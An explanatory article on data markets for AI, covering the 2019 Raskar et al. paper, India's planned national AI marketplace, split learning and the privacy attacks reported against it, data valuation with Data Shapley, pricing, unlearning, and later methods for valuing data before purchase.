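# Raskar and coauthors on data markets for AI: pricing, valuation and governance

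## Before the paper: India's data marketplace plan and MIT's split learning, 2018

*Data Markets to support AI for All* (2019) is a short paper by Ramesh Raskar, Praneeth Vepakomma and Tristan Swedish of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Aalekh Sharan, who had worked on India's national strategy for artificial intelligence. It proposes data markets, in which buyers pay sellers for data or for its use, as a way for small firms to get what they need to build AI without anyone gathering all the data in one place. The paper draws on a 2018 Indian plan for a national AI marketplace and on split learning, a 2018 method from Raskar's group for training a model on data that stays with its owner.

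### Why data is hard to sell

A copy of a dataset is as useful as the original and costs almost nothing to make. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, lists this first among the differences between data and oil in its June 2018 discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. A seller who hands over a file has little power to stop the buyer from passing it on, and the people who produced the data earn nothing when that happens. The amount of data also keeps growing while parts of it go out of date, so a market needs a way to identify what is still worth buying.

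A dataset's value also depends on who is buying it. In an example from NITI Aayog, health records for a million people and education records for the same people are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, because a buyer can link them. But a company that already holds many chest X-rays from one city gains little from another thousand like them. In the 2019 paper, "conditional value" means what a dataset adds for a buyer who already holds certain other data. Raskar and colleagues also point out that data has no convenient measure, such as weight or a count of items, on which to base a price.

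Selling personal data involves a third party, the person the data describes. A diagnostic centre keeps the scans it makes, but it needs its patients' consent before selling the scans. Managing that consent is itself a burden, since a patient may agree to only some uses, for a limited time, or only for buyers they trust.

### The National AI Marketplace

Firms in India were already buying data informally in 2018, through one-off contracts that only large companies had the money and reach to keep negotiating. Sellers had no market price as a reference, and NITI Aayog thought they probably received far too little. A few players held most of the usable data. A startup that wanted to compete with Facebook or Google had to collect data, label it, train a model and sell the result before it had any income.

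The strategy, whose slogan was #AIforAll, used diagnostic centres as an example of data going to waste. These centres collect medical images that could help train disease-prediction models. To use the images itself, a centre would have to hire AI specialists, rent computing power and in effect become an AI company. In a formal market, it could instead get patients' permission, have the images curated and offer them for sale to AI firms, which would build the models. Patients might eventually receive some payment as well.

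NITI Aayog proposed a National AI Marketplace with three modules. The first would trade data. The second would trade annotation, the labelling work that makes raw data usable for training; untrained crowds could label everyday objects, but medical scans would need professionals to check the labels. The third would offer finished models, most likely as a service for which customers pay per use. For the data module the strategy required four features:

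- traceability, so that an audit trail discourages buyers from reselling what they bought;
- access controls;
- compliance with local and international regulations;
- a robust mechanism for discovering prices.

The strategy dismissed the idea of a central, trusted body hosting everyone's data and enforcing these rules. It considered this impractical because most providers would refuse to keep something so easy to copy on someone else's servers, and because of problems with cost and control. It preferred a decentralized design built on blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. Its model was Ocean Protocol, a project that validates data exchanges on a blockchain and lets users stake tokens on which datasets will prove useful. A ledger can record who bought what but cannot by itself detect a buyer who copies a file and sells it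 elsewhere, so traceability would have depended on law and contract at least as much as on the technology.

NITI Aayog also judged that the government was not equipped to build such markets and that private firms should run them, under enabling rules on permissions for personal data, anonymisation, annotation accuracy and cybersecurity. But it allowed that the government might make "an initial effort" to build the platform before competitors arrived.

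The acknowledgments list Sharan among four NITI Aayog staff credited with valuable contributions to the writing. Raskar appears in a separate list of thanks that includes Intel and IBM, with no description of what he contributed. The clearer link between the marketplace and the 2019 paper is Sharan's 2018 talk, "Data Marketplace for AI", which the paper cites on governance.

Within days of the release, the technology lawyer Asheeta Regidi argued in *Niti Aayog’s Paper on AI is a good first step* (2018) that the plan dealt with the concerns of data providers, owners and buyers, but not extensively with those of the people whom the data describes. Regidi asked whether sellers would anonymise the data, how anyone would establish consent, and whether people could see the data traded about them or have it erased. The strategy did call for consent and a data protection law, but it didn't specify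 how these protections would work. Erasure is the hardest to provide, because a right to be forgotten means little once several buyers hold copies. Consent was also an unreliable safeguard, since India still had no data protection framework in February 2019, and Chatham House's *The Problem With India’s ‘AI for All’ Strategy* (2019) called informed consent far from adequate in a country where much of the population had little schooling.

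### How split learning works

Some of these difficulties would shrink if the buyer never received the data. Raskar's group had been working on a way to do this, though for hospitals and banks rather than markets. Gupta and Raskar (2018) set out the method in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, and Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) adapted it to medical settings in *Split learning for health*.

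A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it according to adjustable weights, and passes the result on. Split learning cuts the chain in two at a point called the cut layer. The data owner, or client, keeps the first few layers, F_a. A server with more computing power keeps the rest, F_b. Both sides start from random weights, and one round of training then goes as follows:

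1. The client runs a batch of its data through its own layers and obtains the cut-layer output, X = F_a(data).
2. The client sends X to the server, together with the labels (the correct answers, such as a diagnosis for each scan).
3. The server runs X through its layers, compares the result F_b(X) with the labels and measures the error.
4. The server works backwards from the error to compute gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce it. It updates its own layers and stops at the cut.
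5. The server returns the gradient at the cut layer, and only that, to the client, which continues the backward pass and updates its own layers.

The server has access to the intermediate outputs, the labels and its own layers, but not to the raw data or the client's weights. The client has access to its own data, its own layers and the returned gradients. If the labels are sensitive, a U-shaped arrangement can be used, in which the server sends its output back to the client, which also holds the last layers and computes the error locally. When there are several clients, they train in turn, each starting by copying the latest client-side weights from the previous one. Institutions with different records on the same patients can also take part. For example, a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory each run their own first layers, and the server joins the two outputs.

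Applying F_a and then F_b gives the same output as applying the whole network, and the chain rule guarantees that the gradients match as well. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Gupta and Raskar measured 92.43% accuracy with the split network and 92.45% with an ordinary one. They also divided the data among ten owners. A model trained on one owner's share reached 72.53%, compared with 92.45% for a model trained on all ten shares, which gives some idea of what a small firm might gain from access to other people's data.

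The usual alternative was federated learning, in which every participant trains a full copy of the model and shares its weight updates. In a comparison with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues reported that split learning took 0.1548 teraflops of computing per client and federated learning took 29.4. Split learning needed twice as much network traffic as federated learning with 100 clients, but half as much with 500.

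### What the intermediate outputs reveal

The privacy claim was much weaker than the accuracy claim. Gupta and Raskar said a rigorous security analysis was outside the scope of their paper and offered a sketch instead. They reasoned that the server would need the client's weights to turn X back into the original data. If the client's part of the network includes a fully connected layer with N outputs, those outputs can appear in N! different orders without affecting what the network does. With 4,096 outputs, a server testing one order per second would need longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

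That argument assumes an attacker who tries the orderings one by one. An attacker can instead train a second network to undo the first, without needing the client's exact weights. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi made this the main objection to split learning in *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020). They argued that neural networks are smooth functions that lend themselves to inversion, and that cutting one in two gives little more than "security through obscurity".

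Their attack works because clients accept the server's gradients without checking them. A malicious server trains an encoder and a matching decoder on public data of the same kind as the clients', such as face photographs. It then abandons the agreed task and sends gradients that train the clients' layers to produce outputs like its encoder's. Once they do, the decoder can turn the clients' outputs into close reconstructions of their private data. The server doesn't need a sample of that data or any knowledge of the clients' layers.

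Clients have some chance of noticing a server that cheats this way, because the model stops learning what they agreed to train. Later attacks removed that weakness. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) describes a server that follows the protocol but also trains a simulator of the client's layers on similar data of its own, so the client has nothing unusual to detect. This matters more for a data market than for a group of cooperating hospitals, because the party running the server may well be the customer, who has a commercial reason to want the data without paying for it and probably owns similar data already.

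The U-shaped arrangement does not fully protect the labels, because the gradients that the client sends to the server carry traces of them. This is especially serious for language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment, so their labels are the training text shifted by one place. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that a server which recovers the labels has in effect recovered the text. Firms that adapt a language model to their own documents also usually start from published weights and change them only slightly, which gives the server a good approximation of the client's layers. This largely removes the protection that Gupta and Raskar expected from unknown random weights. One attack in the survey combines the outputs with the gradients and reconstructs text more accurately than attacks that use either alone.

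Raskar's group worked on reducing leakage. The 2019 paper already cites work on this by Vepakomma and others, and *NoPeek* (2020) describes a defence that adds a term to the training objective to penalise statistical dependence, measured by distance correlation, between the raw data and what the client sends. The defence needs no major change to the model. It reduces leakage but does not rule it out, and Pasquini and colleagues reported that their attack overcame defences proposed for split learning up to that time.

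Encryption offers stronger protection. With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on data it cannot read, but this requires a lot of computing and communication, and in some published designs the server's part had to shrink to a single layer. Adding random noise requires less of both but makes the model less accurate. Khan and Michalas reviewed both methods in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025) and found reconstruction effective across so many models and datasets that they regarded the risk as built into split learning.

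A more favorable assessment, *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023), reports experiments on five health datasets in which split learning was as useful as federated learning and had a lower risk of inversion. But federated learning also leaks information, so a hospital deciding whether to sell access still needs to know the absolute risk.

In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) describe a newer defence that compresses the client's output with a fixed random projection, discarding some information before anything leaves the client. In their image experiments, sending as little as one thirty-second of the original numbers preserved more than 95% of the baseline accuracy and made reconstruction up to seven times worse. They state that this kind of compression carries no formal privacy guarantee, so the protection has been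 shown only for the attacks they tried.

In the most recent work, on language models, Politis and Pappas (2026), *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, re-examined one research programme's experiments, in which all 19 split configurations had failed the programme's own criteria. Thirteen had measurable privacy breaches. The other six failed because the model became too much worse or because the server's layers contributed too little. Only four of the 24 required leakage tests had passed calibration, so the true number of breaches could be higher but not lower. In a follow-up, a calibrated test measured what the server could infer about the next character of the text, and all seven redesigned configurations leaked roughly five times the permitted amount. These runs came from a single programme and were chosen after the results were known, so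 they give no failure rate for split learning as a whole. One repair in the same archive did work. Trimming the gradients and adding noise hid which rows in a batch were real and which were decoys, and reduced accuracy only slightly, although nobody had yet tried the stronger reconstruction attacks against it.

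## The May 2019 paper: how to value, price and govern data

Split learning lets a company use data without receiving it, but doesn't determine how much that use is worth. Raskar and colleagues took up this question in May 2019. They were concerned that large firms hold most of the data AI needs, leaving small firms with little to build on. In their example, a diagnostics company wants to buy X-rays from several hospitals. It has to decide which hospitals to buy from and how much to pay each one, ideally before any of them shares its images.

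The paper by Raskar and colleagues consists of a table of ways to value data and several lists of guidelines and suggestions, which they offer as a prompt for discussion. In the abstract, they describe their subject as "a data market technique", but the paper has no formula for a dataset's value, no mechanism for setting a price and no test on data.

*A Marketplace for Data*, by Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), had already set out a much more complete design at MIT. In one example, a logistics company submits its past inventory demand and a bid, such as $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement in its forecasts. Shops are selling data on their foot traffic, and the market adds noise to the data if the bid is below the current price. The market then trains a model, charges the company for the gain in accuracy, divides the money among the shops and updates the price for the next buyer.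 Agarwal and colleagues proved that honest bidding is a buyer's best strategy under these rules. The 2019 paper contains no claim precise enough to prove or refute, so the way to judge it is to try applying its distinctions.

### Ways to value a dataset

A dataset's intrinsic value comes from its contents, mainly how relevant and unique they are, while its extrinsic value comes from supply, demand and bargaining. X-rays of a rare lung disease might be unique and still sell cheaply because only one company wants them.

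Intrinsic value can be absolute, relative or conditional. An absolute valuation is based on one hospital's X-rays alone, for example on how many there are and how well doctors have labelled them. A relative valuation compares several hospitals' collections. A conditional valuation also depends on the images the company already holds, so it may rank last the hospital that came first in the relative valuation.

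A valuation may also be specific to a goal or independent of one. A company that wants to detect tuberculosis can measure how much a hospital's images improve a tuberculosis model, but a company interested in fractures can learn very little from the result. Without a goal, a valuer can only examine general properties such as variety. A seller could publish a score based on these properties once for all buyers, but the score might be high for data that nobody can use.

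The table also distinguishes between buying more records, such as X-rays of additional patients, and buying more attributes, such as blood test results for the same patients. Extra records usually bring diminishing returns, while attributes can be worth more together than apart, as in NITI Aayog's example of linked health and education records. But to combine attributes, sellers have to match individual patients across their files, which is harder to do privately.

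The last entry is valuing data without revealing it. A buyer cannot judge data it has not seen, but has less reason to pay once it has seen all of it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers also cannot observe quality. Marketplaces usually offer a free preview, often just one sample according to *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025). A buyer can learn almost nothing from one X-ray about whether ten thousand others duplicate those it already has. The 2019 paper names the problem but offers no method for solving it, and Raskar's group returned to it from 2022.

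For choosing among sellers, the paper's aim is high relevance with low redundancy, an idea it borrows from statistical feature selection. A statistician with hundreds of possible variables wants a few that predict the outcome well and do not repeat one another. A common procedure gives each candidate the score

relevance to the outcome − average overlap with the variables already chosen,

adds the candidate with the highest score, and repeats. With datasets in place of variables, the diagnostics company would buy first from the hospital whose patients most resemble its own customers, and then from one that is also relevant but different.

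The borrowed score has limits in a decentralized data market. A buyer there holds none of the datasets, so they can't calculate overlap the way a statistician who holds all the variables can. The score also penalises overlap without rewarding combinations, so it can miss two sets of attributes that are useful only together. Finally, it produces only a ranking, so the price still has to be set some other way.

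### A worked example with two hospitals

The following numbers are invented. A company trains a model to read X-rays, and its accuracy depends on whose data it uses.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Hospital A | 80% |
| Hospital B | 78% |
| Both hospitals | 82% |

Hospital B's data is worth 28 points to a company that has nothing and 2 points to a company that already owns A's.

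The paper cites a method for dividing credit in such cases, Data Shapley, from Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*. It needs a fixed collection D of n data sources, a learning algorithm and a performance score. V(S) is the score of a model trained on the sources in the set S. The value of source i is then

φ_i = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / N(S),

where the sum runs over every set S of sources that leaves out i, and N(S) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. This equals the source's average contribution over all the orders in which someone could add the sources. Two hospitals allow two orders:

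- If A comes first, A adds 30 points and B adds 2.
- If B comes first, B adds 28 points and A adds 4.

A's value is (30 + 4)/2 = 17 points and B's is (2 + 28)/2 = 15. The two values add up to the whole improvement of 32 points.

Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula from three conditions. A source that never changes the score gets nothing, two sources that always contribute equally get the same amount, and a source's values on separate scores add up. No other formula meets all three, apart from constant multiples of this one. The simpler leave-one-out method measures the loss from removing one source from the full collection. It would credit A with 4 points and B with 2, leaving the other 26 unassigned. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it would pay nothing to two sellers with identical data.

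Suppose a point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to the company. If it starts with no data and buys from both hospitals, it gains $32,000, and can reasonably split whatever it pays between them in the ratio 17 to 15. But if it already owns A's data, it gains only $2,000 from B's, and would lose $13,000 by paying B's Data Shapley value of $15,000. That value is an average that includes the order in which B comes first, which is no longer possible for this buyer. Data Shapley can divide a known gain among the sellers who produced it, but a price has to start from the conditional value, which depends on what the buyer already holds.

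Even $2,000 is only a ceiling. The actual price would depend on B's costs, rival buyers and bargaining, which are on the extrinsic side of the table. Conditional pricing also gives buyers a reason to lie, because a company with no data could save money by pretending to own A's data.

Sellers can manipulate the split too. If hospital B registers the same data twice under different names, there are three sources and six possible orders for adding them. A comes first in a third of these orders and adds 30 points, and in the rest it adds 4. A's value falls to about 12.7, while the total for B's two accounts rises from 15 to about 19.3. Agarwal and colleagues found the same weakness with two identical sellers, where one raises its share from one-half to two-thirds by adding a copy of its data. They therefore required a market to limit any increase in a seller's total payment from copying to a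 small tolerance.

The person doing the valuing also has discretion. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) showed that small and defensible changes to the performance score can move a lot of value between contributors, and that biased valuers can search with little effort for the version that favours the contributors they prefer. In the two-hospital example, a valuer might argue that a model below 79% is useless in a clinic and count only the points above that line. A's value would become 2 and B's would become 1, so A's share would rise from 53% to 67% although the models are the same. One software package that Diehl and Wilson examined ignores any combination with fewer than five observations by default, and users can easily overlook this.

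The calculation also grows quickly. When Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres as sources of data for predicting cancer, an exact answer would have required training about four million models. They approximated it by sampling random orders of the centres and stopping each one when more data made little difference. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value because its data made predictions worse on average. A count of its records, which doesn't depend on the goal, would not have shown this. They suspected that Nottingham's data hurt predictions because age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, did not differ significantly between its healthy and diagnosed patients.

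Fair shares also depend on which data the market decides to use. If two hospitals have equally good and interchangeable X-rays, a market can earn its maximum revenue by using only one hospital's, and the other hospital gets nothing. In *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026) tried to fix this by guaranteeing each seller a minimum payment. They proved that maximising revenue under such guarantees is NP-hard even with one type of buyer and the same minimum for every seller, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the exact answer.

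If additional datasets bring diminishing returns, an efficient approximation can achieve a fraction of the best revenue and the same fraction of each guaranteed minimum, though that fraction shrinks slowly as the number of sellers grows. Diminishing returns are plausible when datasets add more records. Joseph and colleagues leave open the case in which datasets contribute different attributes and are worth more in combination. The paper's distinction between records and attributes therefore matters for fair payment as well as valuation.

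### The five pricing guidelines

The paper lists five guidelines for pricing. In a working market they would come to roughly this:

- **Liquidity:** buyers and sellers can trade without long negotiations.
- **Traceability:** records show where data came from and who bought it.
- **Consent:** the people whom the data describes have agreed to its use.
- **Neutrality:** the market does not favour particular buyers or sellers.
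- **Recourse:** there is a remedy when something goes wrong after the sale.

Most of these are conditions of sale more than ways to set a price, although they do affect the price. A cautious hospital supplier with documented consent can charge more than one without it. The conditions also conflict with each other, since every check on consent or origin slows trading.

Liquidity is also difficult because a dataset's conditional value differs from one buyer to the next. Shares in a company have a going price because each share is the same to every buyer. In practice, data sellers use standard terms. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) describes one-off licences for fixed archives, subscriptions for data that sellers keep refreshing, and tiers that depend on coverage, delay and permitted uses. Such terms make trading easier, but some buyers pay more than the value the data adds for them and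 others pay much less.

### Recourse after training

If a patient withdraws consent after the diagnostics company has trained its model, the hospital and the company can both delete the X-ray, but the model's weights still reflect it. This may be a legal problem as well as a technical one. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and left regulators to assess each one.

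The cleanest remedy is to retrain the model without the X-ray. Some designs reduce the computation this takes by dividing the training data into parts in advance, so that a deletion affects only one part. This may be practical for a small diagnostic model. For large language models, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) rates exact removal as computationally infeasible and the divided approach as too resource-intensive.

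Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights to approximate a model that never saw the data. It is hard to tell whether they have worked, because a model can stop giving an answer while still holding the underlying information. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that a deployed system may keep the same information in search indexes, caches and an AI agent's memory, and that it can return from there after someone has removed it from the model. They found that testing the model alone is not enough to show that the whole system has lost the information. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the fundamental limits of unlearning as largely unknown, with most results confined to models simpler than neural networks.

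Ordinary deletion is already unreliable. After European regulators examined how organisations handle erasure requests, the EDPB reported that some organisations used inefficient anonymisation instead of deleting data, and that backups caused difficulties.

Even when a model is perfectly retrained after a deletion, anyone who can query it before and after can compare the answers and may learn more about the person whose data was deleted than they could before. Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, also cite a proof that for at least one task that is safe without deletions, a few deletions let an attacker reconstruct almost all the remaining data. In a data market, deleting one hospital's data as recourse could therefore expose another hospital's patients.

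Kaplan and colleagues propose a stricter standard that limits what the entire sequence of answers reveals. They meet it for sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering with no substantial loss of accuracy compared with guaranteeing privacy alone. These products are much simpler than a trained neural network.

Paying people can reduce withdrawals. Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, modelled a mobile network operator that pays customers to leave their data in its model. The operator announces a rising price, and each customer decides how much data to leave in. In simulations, this produced at least 99% of the welfare of a scheme with full information about customers' preferences. Payment doesn't help a customer who refuses every offer, so a data market that promises recourse still needs a way to remove that customer's data from the model. Otherwise it can offer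 only compensation, or a promise not to use the data in the next model.

### Selling data once

The paper's discussion of pricing includes the idea that data should be "sold once". Data is easy to copy, so this is hard to enforce, even when a suspicious copy turns up. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, it is hard to establish that two datasets are the same because someone can split a dataset, mix parts of it with other data and keep most of its usefulness.

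One way round the problem is to sell something other than the data. Buyers in the market of Agarwal and colleagues receive only predictions. Kruger and Georg (2026), in *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens*, built a prototype that sells permission to run a particular program. It works as follows:

1. Data owners place encrypted records in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the machine.
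2. They issue a limited number of tokens, each tied to one approved program.
3. An analyst buys a token and redeems it, which destroys it.
4. The protected area checks that the program matches the token, runs it and returns only the result.

The owners can therefore limit how many times anyone uses the data, which is probably the closest enforceable equivalent to selling it once. The limit does not cover the results. If the approved program trains a model, the buyer can copy that model any number of times, and the results may also reveal something about the records. The prototype runs only basic programs on ordinary processors, and the Intel technology it relies on has known weaknesses that can leak information.

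Another option is to allow resale and share the proceeds. In *Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading*, Ma, Xin and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which each buyer may improve the data and sell it to several others, with part of every payment going back to earlier sellers. They proved that, under mild assumptions, this never reduces the set of cases in which a trade occurs and can increase it. In one of their examples, a trader loses 2 on buying the data but receives 2.5 from a later sale, so the purchase is worthwhile.

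Revenue sharing may be more realistic for a hospital than a ban on resale, but it works only for sales the market can observe, because a buyer who resells privately keeps the whole payment. It also doesn't help a patient who agreed to let one company use an X-ray but didn't agree to its use by later buyers.

### Obstacles to sharing and ideas for governance

Raskar and colleagues name four obstacles to sharing data: incentives, ease, trust and regulation. A hospital may gain nothing from sharing, lack staff to prepare the files, fear what a buyer will do with them, or face legal limits. Payment directly addresses the lack of incentive and may cover the cost of preparing the files. Keeping the data with its owner helps with trust, although split learning can still leak information. Regulation can prohibit a sale regardless of the price.

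When payment is a problem, institutions can trade data for data instead. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) analyses a simple contract in which each pair of participants shares the smaller of the two amounts they have collected. A hospital with 10,000 scans and one with 3,000 would each give the other 3,000. This could suit public hospitals that are not allowed to sell records, but it would not help a startup with no data to exchange, and the 2019 paper aimed to help small firms.

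The paper makes seven suggestions for governance, including national exchange nodes, "clean data" credits and treating data as labor. A national node could keep the catalogue, consent records and sales history while the data stayed with its owners, which would fit a decentralized market. But a government that both ran the node and bought data through it would have trouble staying neutral. Credits for clean data would need an agreed definition of "clean", because accurate labels, lawful collection and the absence of duplicates require different tests.

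Data as labor is the idea that people should be paid for the data they generate, much as they are for work. The two-hospital example shows how small these payments might be. If hospital B's X-rays came from 10,000 patients and the hospital passed on its entire $15,000, each patient would receive $1.50. If the buyer already owned hospital A's data and paid the full $2,000 that B's data was then worth to it, each patient would receive 20 cents.

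## Measuring a dataset's value before buying it, 2022 to 2024

In the two-hospital example, the company already knew how accurate a model trained on each hospital's X-rays would be. In practice, it could find out only by training the models, which would require the X-rays. Economists call this problem Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. Buyers hesitate to pay for files they haven't checked, but sellers refuse to open them before payment.

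Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, worked out how much a buyer can conclude from the free samples on marketplaces such as Datarade and Snowflake. The buyer measures how far each vendor's sample is from a reference sample, and a theorem gives how much closer one vendor's sample must be than another's before the buyer can be reasonably sure that its full data is better. The part of that margin due to chance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes samples four times as large. The guarantee assumes that vendors draw their samples at random, but they have an obvious reason to pick their best files.

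Raskar's group looked for ways sellers could avoid handing over any files. In three papers from 2022 to 2024, the seller runs a calculation on its own data and returns the result.

### Relevance and diversity without a task

In *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation*, Amiri, Berdoz and Raskar (2022) assume that the buyer already has some data, possibly public, and value a seller's data by comparing it with the buyer's. They cite the 2019 paper for the idea that a dataset's value depends on the buyer.

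The comparison uses principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies most. In a table of heights and weights, for example, the main direction is roughly overall size, because tall people tend to weigh more. The exchange works as follows:

1. The buyer computes the principal components of its data, u_1 to u_d, and the variance λ_i along each one.
2. It sends the directions to the seller through a broker, but not the variances.
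3. The seller computes how much its own data varies in the same directions, λ̂_i = ‖(1/n) SᵀS u_i‖, where S is its table of n records with every column centred on zero.
4. Both sides send their variances to the broker, who calculates two scores between 0 and 1.

The scores multiply a fraction for each direction and take the d-th root:

relevance = [∏ min(λ_i, λ̂_i) / max(λ_i, λ̂_i)]^(1/d)

diversity = [∏ |λ_i − λ̂_i| / max(λ_i, λ̂_i)]^(1/d)

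Amiri and colleagues give an example with two directions, where the buyer's variances are 1.01 and 0.23 and the seller's are 0.53 and 0.47. The relevance is √(0.53/1.01 × 0.23/0.47), or about 0.51, and the diversity is about 0.49. They suggest aiming for roughly 0.5 on each, with more diversity for buyers who already have plenty of data.

"Diversity" here means difference from the buyer's data, not variety within the seller's. It adds little to the relevance score, since the two fractions add up to exactly 1 in every direction and the final scores can never add up to more than 1. Because the fractions are multiplied, diversity is zero if the buyer and seller have equal variance in any single direction, however much they differ elsewhere.

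In the main image experiment, the buyer had about 6,000 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and each seller had about 10,000 images. Relevance fell and diversity rose as the sellers' digits shifted from 0–4 towards 5–9, and a seller with all ten digits scored close to 0.5 on both. Sellers of clothing photographs had higher diversity than any seller of digits. A seller whose images were random noise had the highest diversity, so a buyer cannot use the diversity score without the relevance score.

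These results match common sense. But Amiri and colleagues never trained a model on the data the buyer would have bought, so the experiment doesn't show that data from a seller with better scores is worth more. The formulas also leave out the amount of data. If the table contains only features, a hospital that mislabelled every scan gets the same scores as one that labelled every scan correctly.

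Xu and colleagues object that a buyer may have no suitable data to compare with. A startup entering a new field, the kind of firm the 2019 paper was meant to help, is especially likely to have none. Xu and colleagues instead use a mixture of all the vendors' samples as the reference, though its quality depends on what most vendors are selling.

### Eight measures compared

In *Data Measurements for Decentralized Data Markets*, Lu, Amiri and Raskar (2024) removed the broker and tested the 2022 formulas against six alternatives. The buyer runs about 100 sample images through CLIP, a public model that turns each image into 512 numbers, and finds the first ten principal components of the results. The buyer sends these ten directions to every seller as a query. Each seller runs its own images through CLIP, measures them along the buyer's directions and replies.

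In the benchmark, "overlap" is the 2022 relevance formula and "difference" is the 2022 diversity formula. "Volume", a diversity measure that other researchers published in 2021, reflects how large a region the seller's data fills along the buyer's directions. A thousand X-rays of one patient fill a smaller region than one X-ray each of a thousand patients.

One test had 20 sellers, each with a different image collection, and a buyer whose sample came from one of those collections. A good relevance measure should rank the matching seller first. In another test, 500 sellers offered the same general kind of medical images but with different mixtures of classes. Lu and colleagues trained a model on each seller's data and checked whether the model's performance on the buyer's task correlated with the seller's score.

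| Measure | Average rank of matching seller | Correlation, two classes | Correlation, several classes | Correlation, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.28 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Volume | 3.64 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Difference | 19.47 | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.26 |

Relevance measures were best at finding the matching seller, and volume was best at predicting which seller's data would produce a good model. A buyer could therefore use overlap or cosine similarity to make a shortlist and volume to choose from it, much as the 2019 paper proposed looking for high relevance and low redundancy. But volume is a rough guide, accounting for only about 8%, 13% and 29% of the variation in performance on the three tasks if the reported figures are ordinary linear correlations.

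The 2022 diversity formula was almost guaranteed to finish near last in the ranking test because it gives a score near zero to data that resembles the buyer's. Its negative correlations are more damaging, though the test was not quite fair to it. Lu and colleagues trained each model on the seller's data alone, without adding the buyer's existing data, so the test did not measure how well a seller's data filled the buyer's gaps. Whether the formula captures this conditional value, as intended, remains untested.

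The comparison with established valuation methods is weaker still, because those methods used no information about the buyer. KNN Shapley, a fast version of Data Shapley, and LAVA each valued part of a seller's data against the rest of that seller's data. KNN Shapley had average correlations of 0.02 to 0.10, and LAVA's were near zero.

Volume also had the advantage of falling when sellers padded their collections with copies. The other measures barely changed until the copying was extreme, as in a collection of 10,000 images with only 50 different ones. Blurring and other damage to the images lowered every score except "difference", which rose.

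A seller can also lie about its results. Lu and colleagues propose mixing the real query with decoys based on unrelated data, and distrusting any seller who also scores well on the decoys. Overlap scores on the real query were 2.88 times the median decoy score. The ratio was 1.39 for volume and 1.02 for simple distance between averages, the latter too low to distinguish the real query from the decoys. The sellers in this experiment were all honest, so it measured how well the scores separated the queries but didn't test the method on a cheating seller. In a market that trades only chest X-rays, a dishonest seller could probably guess which query was real.

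### Choosing records with Data Shapley

A buyer who has found a good seller may be able to afford only some of the records. Zhu, Prashant and colleagues point out in *KAIROS* (2025) that measures for whole datasets, including the 2022 ones, do not extend naturally to single records. Data Shapley does score each record, but researchers had reported mixed results from choosing the records with the highest scores, and some found this no better than choosing at random.

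Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, proved that without assumptions about how performance depends on the data, no rule based only on Data Shapley scores can reliably beat guessing when comparing two sets. Their example has three data owners and a test that covers three kinds of case equally. In one situation, each owner has data for a different kind. In the other, owners 1 and 2 both have data for the same two kinds and owner 3 has data for the remaining one. In this second situation, buying from owners 1 and 3 covers all three kinds, while buying from owners 1 and 2 covers only two. But all three owners have a Data Shapley value of one-third in both situations, so the scores can't be used to tell these pairs apart.

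Data Shapley works when the main task is to avoid bad data. Wang and colleagues proved that it selects the best set of a given size if that set consists of all the clean records and replacing a bad record with a clean one never makes a set worse. In their experiments, its choices matched or beat the best of 50,000 random choices when many labels were wrong, but were about as good as an average random choice when the data was clean.

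One explanation, from Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, is that accuracy combines performance on several tasks, such as recognising each disease, and a single score can't show which task a record helps with. The top-scoring records may therefore be near-copies or come from one class. They instead score each record separately on individual validation examples, then combine the scores so that further help with an example already covered counts for less. They report large improvements for little extra computing. Their method still needs labelled validation examples and enough access to the data to calculate the scores, so it is more useful to someone who already holds the data than to someone deciding whether to buy it.

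In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025), random selection needed nearly all the data to reliably reach the 69.6% accuracy target within 100 rounds. Data Shapley reached it with 60% of the data, but only after about 25 preparatory rounds that used every record.

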